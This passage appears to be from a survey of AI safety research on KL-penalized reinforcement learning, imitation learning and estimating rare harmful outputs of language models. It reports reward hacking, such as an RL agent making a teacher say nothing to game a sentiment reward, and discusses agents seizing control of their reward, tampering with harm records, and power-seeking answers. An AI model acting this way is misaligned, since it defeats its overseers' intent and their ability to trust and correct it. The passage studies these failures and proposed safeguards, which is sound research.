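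The theorem uses an idealized version of the Bayesian imitator described earlier. This version assigns every computer program that could predict the demonstrator a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits.

Now take any event that has never happened before. It can be anything a program can recognize, such as a history after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof shows that the imitator has to leave some probability on an abrupt change of behavior after this event:

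1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Build a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward-seeking policy and the switch between them. If this takes b extra bits, the second program starts with at least 2^−b times the weight of the first.
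3. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. The same is true for every program that predicts the demonstrator. After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−b times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

If the agent follows the reward-seeking policy from the event onward, its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most b bits, or 0.69 × b nats. For b = 20, that is 13.9 nats, however many steps the agent takes. Before the event, the agent can copy the imitator, which adds no KL divergence and leaves its whole KL allowance for later.

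In the theorem, b has four parts:

K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function (here, the total reward), and E is the event. The third part, which is needed to search for the policy, multiplies the target utility v by the probability h that the imitator gave to the history so far. The last part, d, is a small constant. A very short program can add up rewards, so the sum of these parts can be small if the event and the third part are both simple.

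More recordings tighten the limit only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened (a later section considers how quickly this occurs). Recordings could provide evidence against Krueger's planner with a missing human limit whenever it predicted something people didn't do, but the two programs here make the same predictions until it is too late.

The theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that a model that imitates people until a special moment is needlessly complicated. Twenty extra bits of length make such a model about a million times less plausible, which gives some protection if the imitator simply samples its actions. But an optimizer can select an action that the imitator would sample only once in a million times.

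The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. It also measures reward by the learner's own predictions, which may be poor in a strange situation. Still, an agent may be able to predict rewards in a new situation even when an imitator can't predict normal human behavior there, because goals often carry over to new situations more easily than methods do. For example, it is easy to tell whether someone has won a game or arrived safely, even when nobody knows what a person would have done along the way.

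The claim that near-maximal reward would be catastrophic is a separate premise. Cohen and colleagues defend it by arguing that a capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it. This is plausible for an agent with long-term goals and real power, but much less so for one that only writes short answers.

Using another measure of distance would not fix the problem. *Total variation distance* is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 1% of the probability to a catastrophic action produces a distance of only 1%, even if people never take that action. A second theorem in the paper shows that, under a limit on total variation distance, the agent makes an action more likely only if it is optimal for reward, even when the base model imitates people perfectly.

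### The teacher who says nothing

The researchers also looked for this effect in a real language model, the base model of Mixtral. They had it continue a conversation between a teacher and a student, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was according to DistilBERT, a small model that classifies sentiment. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

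The KL limit also used Mixtral as its base model. A fixed penalty per token had worked badly, because it either stopped mattering once the agent found a rewarding strategy or was so strong that the agent never learned. The researchers therefore built a network that kept the agent within a KL budget for the whole conversation, and they gradually raised that budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

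With 20 nats, the agent learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but couldn't always keep the student silent.

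Most of the KL divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies. After that, staying silent added little KL, because Mixtral had started to predict more silence. Loops in ordinary text sustain themselves in a similar way, but here the agent started the loop to earn reward. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total KL, empty replies remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the average KL per token had halved. They advise developers to watch the total KL, not the KL per token.

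GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher with less optimization:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

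The silence may be a non-human error. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an agent always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," so they infer that the agent is further from human behavior than from Mixtral. That seems likely, but they didn't check Mixtral's training text. If it contains blank dialogue templates, some of the silence could be faithful copying.

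The researchers observed an optimizer shifting an imitator into a simple pattern for a small, mostly one-time penalty. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and they don't claim that it confirms the theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it earns the most reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple. Mixtral also isn't an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the researchers consider both the model and the training too weak to show the full predicted failure.

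A tighter KL budget would make such shifts harder, but it would also prevent useful behavior that people don't show, such as a winning chess move that no club player would see. The paper acknowledges this drawback, which also applies to its proposed remedy, a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain (covered in a later section).

### When the reward has extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of the reward, even if the base model is a perfect imitator. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. If their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, the error distribution is *heavy-tailed*.

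If the reward is heavy-tailed, an agent can get an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t^3. Rewards above a million then occur once in 10^18 outputs. If the agent produces them once in 10,000 outputs instead, its average reward rises by at least 100, but its KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats. If the high rewards come entirely from errors in the reward, the other 9,999 outputs are no better than before, and the true utility may not have improved at all. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

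If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of true utility, the best policy achieves arbitrarily high true utility as β falls toward zero, provided that true utility has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models for language, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, making it a poor way to exploit the reward model. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it doesn't rule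 out others that exploit the model much more effectively.

Even with light tails, optimization may lower true utility, because the error probably isn't independent of it. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that too much optimization against a learned reward model lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because outputs with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell offer another explanation, compatible with the first, in which the agent amplifies simple behaviors that the base model failed to rule out.

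The two problems need different solutions. Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can create new errors. For example, a trading agent whose rewards and losses are capped has no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passes the cap. Theorem 1 already assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1, so a cap doesn't prevent the failure it describes. In the Mixtral experiment, no reply could earn more than 1 point, and the agent still learned to say nothing.

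## Can rare harmful outputs be estimated before they happen?

Best-of-1,000 sampling can make an imitator's rare errors up to a thousand times more common. Developers who build on an imitator therefore need to know how likely it is to do things they have never seen it do. Counting failures in tests can't measure very low rates. Other methods can estimate lower rates, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their use on language models as "still in its infancy".

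### What a clean test shows

Suppose an imitator fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean test rules out that value with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit, for large n, of

p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a billion, engineers need three billion trials without a failure, which would take a robot about 95 years at one trial per second. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If developers add best-of-1,000 sampling and want the same assurance for the whole system, the imitator alone has to pass three trillion trials.

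Developers can test a language model far more times than a robot, but the model also has far more users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a billion still means two or three failures a day. Any limit that testing sets on the failure rate also holds only for inputs like those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker's inputs.

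### A predictor that misplaces one millionth

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized a scheme that would train about a million predictors of human behavior, in the hope that at least one was faithful, and use people's actual answers to eliminate the others. He calculated how long it would take to expose a faulty predictor this way.

Suppose a faulty predictor matches people exactly, except that it moves one millionth of its probability to harmful outputs. A faithful predictor would assign about 1.000001 times as much probability as the faulty one to whatever a real person writes. After a million human samples, the odds in favor of the faithful predictor would grow by a factor of only about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million samples. Each sample in the scheme was a person thinking for a day, so that is about 19,000 years of work. Yudkowsky doubled the figure to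 14 million because some of the million predictors could gain a misleading lead by chance, and he suspected that each bad predictor might require that many samples.

Yudkowsky was worried about outputs whose harm nobody can see. If people could recognize the harmful outputs, testing would be easier, because engineers could sample from the predictor instead of from people, and three million samples would probably reveal a harmful output.

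Christiano's best guess was that a fixed number of human samples per bad predictor would be enough "under plausible assumptions". He called this a tricky math problem but didn't describe a solution. The scheme already saved samples by questioning people only where the predictors disagreed. If all the misplaced probability falls in one situation in a million, a single question there might expose the fault. This doesn't help if the misplaced probability is spread evenly, as in Yudkowsky's calculation. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could find the disagreements, because there are too many possible messages to list and compare. By then Christiano had become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons, including that a million predictors wouldn't be enough.

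### Estimating the probability of one token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods other than counting for estimating how often a random input would make a model produce one particular token. The models were three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and each always chose its most probable next token. The inputs were random strings of a certain kind, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words.

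They first ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to measure the true frequencies. They then selected tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

The first approach is *importance sampling*:

1. Choose a new distribution of inputs that produces the target token more often.
2. Run the model on inputs from the new distribution.
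3. Give each input that produces the target a weight, which is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. All other inputs get a weight of zero.
4. Average the weights.

Suppose only one input produces the target, and it has a probability of one in a million. If the new distribution picks that input half the time, half the runs count as two in a million and the rest count as zero. The average is one in a million, the correct probability, and a few dozen runs are enough to estimate it.

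Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together make the rare output more likely. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the target. The second approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need one:

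1. Run the model on random inputs and record its internal activity just before it produces an output.
2. Split each record into two parts. One part lies along a direction that favors the target token, and the other contains everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
4. Calculate the share of artificial records that would produce the target.

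This treats the two parts as independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Their extreme values could still occur together more or less often than they would if the parts were independent.

Both versions of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat a simple method that fits a bell curve. The bell-curve method was barely better than always guessing the same number.

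The ranking depends partly on how the methods are scored. If the true probability is one in a million, Wu and Hilton's loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that developers wouldn't know the true frequencies. When they repeated the test without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

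Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that works in stages. It starts with many patterns of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If a tenth pass at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best. An estimator that errs on the high side may be the better choice for catastrophic actions, where a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss.

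The benchmark is uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a one-in-a-billion chance appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the frequency treated as true has a standard error of about 48%. The models are also tiny. Developers could block a single unwanted token, but Wu and Hilton note that the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising, because estimating an output's probability can be easier than finding an input that produces it. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model that misbehaves only after a hidden cue could pose a similar problem. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for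 deceptive alignment on a range of inputs so wide that anything the model might receive after release has some small probability of being included. No current method can do this for a large model.

### Estimating the probability of a harmful answer

A language model that samples its answers can give thousands of safe answers to the same question and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

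| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the figures in the last column. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did.

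Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by using importance sampling on the answers instead of the inputs. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activity that made harmful answers more likely. They then sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original model. Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The method can also miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

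Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe version. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the unfinished ones that look most likely to become harmful, based on the model's internal activity. If 2 of 100 unfinished answers look risky, the method might replace them with 50 copies that share their original 2% weight, or 0.04% each, and keep 50 of the others to share the remaining 98%. If 5 of the 50 copies end up harmful and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average even if the signal of risk is poor, although it is then noisier.

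Most of these harmful answers aren't non-human errors, since people write fraudulent emails too. The same methods could estimate non-human errors, but they need a test that recognizes such errors, which the KL limit does not.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of many future queries will be. They call the probability that a query produces some behavior its *elicitation probability*. A query that fails to produce the behavior in one test may still have an elicitation probability of 1%, and this hidden variation is what makes a forecast possible:

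1. Draw a small set of test queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
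5. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000.

Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the top query in 100 and one in a thousand for the top query in 1,000. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top query's probability to its square root. The forecast is therefore about 3% for the top query in 10,000 and 18% for the top query in 100,000.

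Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most tests, the behavior was one specific sentence of instructions, because calculating its probability takes little compute.

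The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but on average they were off by a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of 3,000 or more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

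The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any instruction were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no test instruction had raised the probability above one half, which is when a forecast matters most.

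A deployment can be risky even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, while real attackers adapt.

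The method depends on the worst queries getting worse gradually, but some failures might come without warning. If a model, like the programs in the last section, began seeking reward only after some new event, its elicitation probabilities would not rise on any query without that event, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

### Looking for the worst case

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* sets the goal of training a system that never takes a catastrophic action, rather than estimating how often it will take one. The approach assumes that someone can recognize a catastrophic action during training, including in an invented situation, so developers don't have to wait for a real catastrophe to learn from it.

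It also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens around it. The judge therefore has to assess the system's choices, not just their outcomes. An earthquake can ruin the outcome of any decision, so if the judge looked only at outcomes, there might be no such policy.

In one approach, a "red team" repeatedly searches for situations in which the system would act catastrophically, and developers train the system on what the team finds. Christiano saw serious problems with this and didn't think it could work alone, but thought developers could combine it with other techniques. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he listed finding dangerous situations as one of three routes to reliability, along with proofs and an understanding of the system's internals.

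The red team's search is a form of *adversarial training*. As with the panda classifier, a search can find failures that random testing would almost never reveal, but failures may still exist even if the search finds none.

*Verification* tries to prove that no failure exists. For the panda classifier, the proof is easy. Changes of up to 0.004 per number can lower the log odds of "panda" by at most 6, so no such change can alter the answer if the probability of "panda" starts above 99.75%. The proof covers every permitted change, including those nobody would think to test. Large networks are much harder to analyze. Verification also requires a precise definition of failure, which is easy to write for a changed label but hard to write for helping someone seize power.

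*Transparency* means studying the network's internal activity for signs of trouble. For example, Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature became more active before ordinary tests detected any misalignment. A signal like this is useful only if researchers know which features to watch.

Developers could also use estimation methods in training, by adjusting a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. Wu and Hilton explain that doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, since it means finding harmful inputs and training on them. With activation extrapolation, developers could in principle reduce the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it.

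## Can an imitator be built to ask for help instead of guessing?

Engineers could try to prevent an imitator's failures by having it ask the demonstrator whenever it is unsure what they would do. DAgger also queries the demonstrator, but its theory assumes that engineers can restart the task as often as they like. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues point out that a driving program can't restart after crashing its only car, and a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client. Their *conservative imitator* learns during a single run and acts only where all its plausible models of the demonstrator allow the action.

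### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a set of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability to every action in every situation, and each has a starting weight that represents how plausible it is before any data arrive. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It multiplies each model's starting weight by the probabilities the model gave to the demonstrator's past actions, then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Its own past actions don't count as evidence.
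2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Engineers choose α, a small number, in advance.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

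Suppose an imitator has to turn a mug the right way up. It has two models of the operator, weighted 70% and 30%, and it keeps both because α is 1%.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator acts on its own | Total, if Model 1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the left arm | 60% | 30% | 30% | 48% |
| Use the right arm | 40% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Throw the mug | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the operator | | | 30% | |

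The last column adds the operator's choices when the imitator asks. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models by weight and throw the mug 3% of the time.

The imitator uses the right arm 1.3 times as often as the operator would, which is the maximum possible. As long as it keeps the true model, its own probability of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's, and asking for help adds θ times the demonstrator's probability. The total is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, and never more than double it.

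### The theorems

Let w be the starting weight of the model that matches the demonstrator exactly, and let A be the number of possible actions. The main results use the quantity

s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

*Limited querying* (Theorem 1) bounds the expected sum of θ³ over all steps by s, however long the run, so the imitator asks less and less often. The total number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

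Theorem 2 limits the chance that the imitator ever drops the true model to α/w.

The other guarantees apply as long as the imitator keeps the true model. The strongest guarantees also require that neither the demonstrator nor the world reacts differently depending on who chose an action. Theorem 4 limits KL(imitator, human), which is the stricter direction. Ordinary imitation training can't target it. Over T steps, this divergence grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per step falls toward zero.

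*Preserving unlikeliness* (Theorem 5) concerns any event within the first T steps. Suppose it would have probability p if the demonstrator acted the whole time. The probability that it happens under the imitator, without the true model ever being dropped, is at most

T²s / [ln(T²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (T²s)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

This limit falls to zero as p does, but very slowly. When p is extremely small, squaring it only reduces the limit to about an eighth of its previous value. But the theorem holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier theories of imitation assume a maximum loss.

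### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and an Instagram-friendly look. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible agents, and the imitator had a model of each. The imitator used an α of 10^-14.

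A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations they get more than 100 times better than the right set does. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits as soon as the agency recommends a restaurant without one.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight include a request, so it handled roughly 96% of the recommendations by itself. This is limited evidence, though, since 20 runs without losing a client are compatible with up to a 14% chance of losing one in each run.

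The imitator was very cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, its most plausible model gave a particular recommendation a probability of 22%. The imitator gave it only 11%, because it still kept a model that the data had made about four million times less plausible.

### Putting numbers into the guarantee

The agent has 17 possible actions, counting doing nothing. If all the models start with equal weight, w is 1/531,441 and s is about 2.2 × 10^50. Over 32,768 steps, T²s is about 2.3 × 10^59. The limit in Theorem 5 falls below 1 only if p is less than about

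exp(−(T²s)^(1/3)) = exp(−6 × 10^19)

This number has about 27 quintillion zeros after the decimal point. Every sequence of requests and recommendations that can occur in the simulation with the real agent is far more likely, with a probability of at least exp(−235,000). In this experiment, Theorem 5 therefore guarantees something only about events that are impossible under the demonstrator.

The number is so extreme because the proof relies on a very loose limit on querying. Theorem 1 implies at most (T²s)^(1/3) questions on average, or 6 × 10^19 in 32,768 steps, but the imitator asked 487. A much simpler argument gives a tighter limit here. Each action's probability at most doubles, so a whole sequence becomes at most 2^32,768 times as likely. This gives a limit below 1 for any p under exp(−22,713). Theorem 5 gives a tighter limit than the simple argument only after about 6.5 × 10^50 steps.

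Choosing a different α wouldn't make the bound useful. Theorem 2 helps only if α is below w, and even with α equal to w, p would have to be less than about exp(−3 × 10^11).

The theory still provides two guarantees. The imitator will never do something the demonstrator would never do, as long as it keeps the true model. With the toy example's numbers, the chance that it ever drops that model is at most 5.3 × 10^-9, or about one in 190 million. This bound holds for the entire run, however long, and also for the client who always demands a Michelin star. Supporting the same claim by testing would take more than 500 million clean runs.

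The imitator's chance of taking any single catastrophic action is also well controlled. Suppose the demonstrator would take that action with probability at most ε in any situation the imitator might reach. While the imitator keeps the true model, the expected number of catastrophic actions is at most

ε × (T + expected number of questions)

With 487 questions, that is only 1.5% more than εT. If ε is one in a billion, the chance of any catastrophic action during the run is about one in 30,000. The condition is demanding because it covers strange situations that the demonstrator would normally never get into.

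The enormous numbers matter for events made up of many acts. The demonstrator might find each act reasonable when it comes up but almost never produce the whole sequence. Small shifts in probability can multiply over such a sequence, and the theory gives little protection against this.

### When no model is exactly right

All of this depends on *realizability*, the assumption that one of the models on the imitator's list matches the demonstrator exactly. The researchers made this true in the travel agency by drawing the agent from that list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no model will match a real person exactly. They think it's plausible that if the best available model rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too, but they haven't proved it.

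One reason for doubt is that the data favor models with a low imitation loss, and such a model can still give a catastrophic action a probability of one in a million. The imitator asks for help when the models it has kept disagree, so it won't ask if they all make the same mistake.

Engineers could make realizability more plausible by including a very wide range of models, such as every program that runs fast enough, again weighted by length. But if the shortest program that matches a particular person has a million bits, w is about 2^−1,000,000, and engineers would have to make α even smaller to be confident of keeping the true model. The theoretical limit on querying grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w when α is below w, so it would be too large to be useful in practice.

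Recording the demonstrator for a while before the imitator starts to act can help. The true model's weight roughly doubles at each step where models with half the total weight confidently predict the wrong action. It rises much more slowly if each wrong model differs from the demonstrator at a different moment, because the recordings then eliminate only a few models at a time.

Engineers must also choose α without knowing w. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true model. If it is too small, the imitator keeps asking for help because of very implausible models, long after the data should have settled the matter. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w but have no general method for estimating w.

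### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

An optimizer that stays close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator can exploit the imitator's errors. To prevent this, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using the conservative imitator as the base model for the KL penalty. The paper describes this as replacing the rule in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

In the mug example, suppose Model 1 is right and an optimizer earns the most reward by always throwing the mug. The optimizer's KL divergence from the ordinary Bayesian imitator, which throws the mug 3% of the time, is only 3.5 nats. Its divergence from the conservative imitator is infinite, as is its divergence from the operator.

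As long as the conservative imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's KL divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator. If developers limit the agent's divergence from the imitator to 10 nats, its divergence from the demonstrator can't exceed 10 nats either.

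This also helps with models that copy people until some new event and then start seeking reward. Under the minimum rule, such a model can lower an action's probability but cannot raise it above the probability the true model assigns. When the new event occurs, the models disagree and the imitator asks for help.

The models may disagree so much that no action has any probability left. The optimizer must then be able to refuse to act, and ideally it asks a person. Developers could discourage unnecessary refusals by giving unfinished runs a utility of zero. The remedy still doesn't prevent an optimizer from making rare human actions common.

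### A cautious judge of harm

The same caution can apply to an agent that doesn't imitate anyone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate system that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. If the committee instead uses its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger.

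Their oracle decides which theories of the world to keep by the same rule the conservative imitator uses for models of the demonstrator. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the highest that any kept theory gives. If α is less than δ × w, where w is now the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability at every step.

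Bengio and colleagues tested the oracle on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted possibilities for how the levers paid out. A payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the game, so seeking high rewards was dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With α close to 0, the oracle blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the oracle performed about as well as a simpler method that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The theoretical guarantee required an α below 1/1,024. Even a judge that knew the true risks didn't solve the problem when it allowed too much risk per action, because a 10% chance of an explosion per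 action gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps.

The oracle may also help stop an agent from tampering with records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, the oracle probably keeps both. If tampering is harm under the true theory, the oracle could then block the first attempt.

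In practice, a neural network would have to approximate these calculations, and its estimates could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since an agent might learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates. They also don't know how to limit false alarms, because simple theories that fit all the data may still classify harmless actions as harmful.

### Progress toward practical versions

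Nobody can compute the weights of every possible program, so the conservative imitator has to be approximated. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls how to do this an open question. It suggests that a small group of trained models might be a step in the right direction. But where catastrophe is possible, it doesn't endorse relying on such a group without a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

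Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed an efficient method for combining several existing models:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives this output. For a language model, this means multiplying the probabilities of the tokens.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
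4. If the method rejects the output, try again. After R rejections, give no answer.

When s and R are both 1, each output's probability is exactly the lowest that any model gives it, as in the conservative imitator. In general, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. Suppose three of five models each hide a vulnerability in their code once in a billion outputs. With s = 3 and R = 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100 million outputs, even if the other two models do it every time.

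This works even when nobody can recognize a harmful output, which was Yudkowsky's concern about hidden transmitters. But the guarantee is relative to the system's safest models, not to a person. If all the models share a non-human error, combining them doesn't remove it. This is a serious limitation because networks trained on similar data often make similar mistakes.

The method also depends on the models giving similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the system rarely answers. If the minimum rule were applied to every token and left 1% of the probability unassigned each time, the imitator would ask about ten questions in a 1,000-token answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected outputs instead of giving no answer.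 This makes the system more useful, but the extra answers come from cases where the original method found too little agreement.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents another approach, which doesn't use Bayesian calculations. It assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, so the agent can ask for help when a situation is too unlike those it has asked about. The paper first proves that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor (the demonstrator) could always avoid one.

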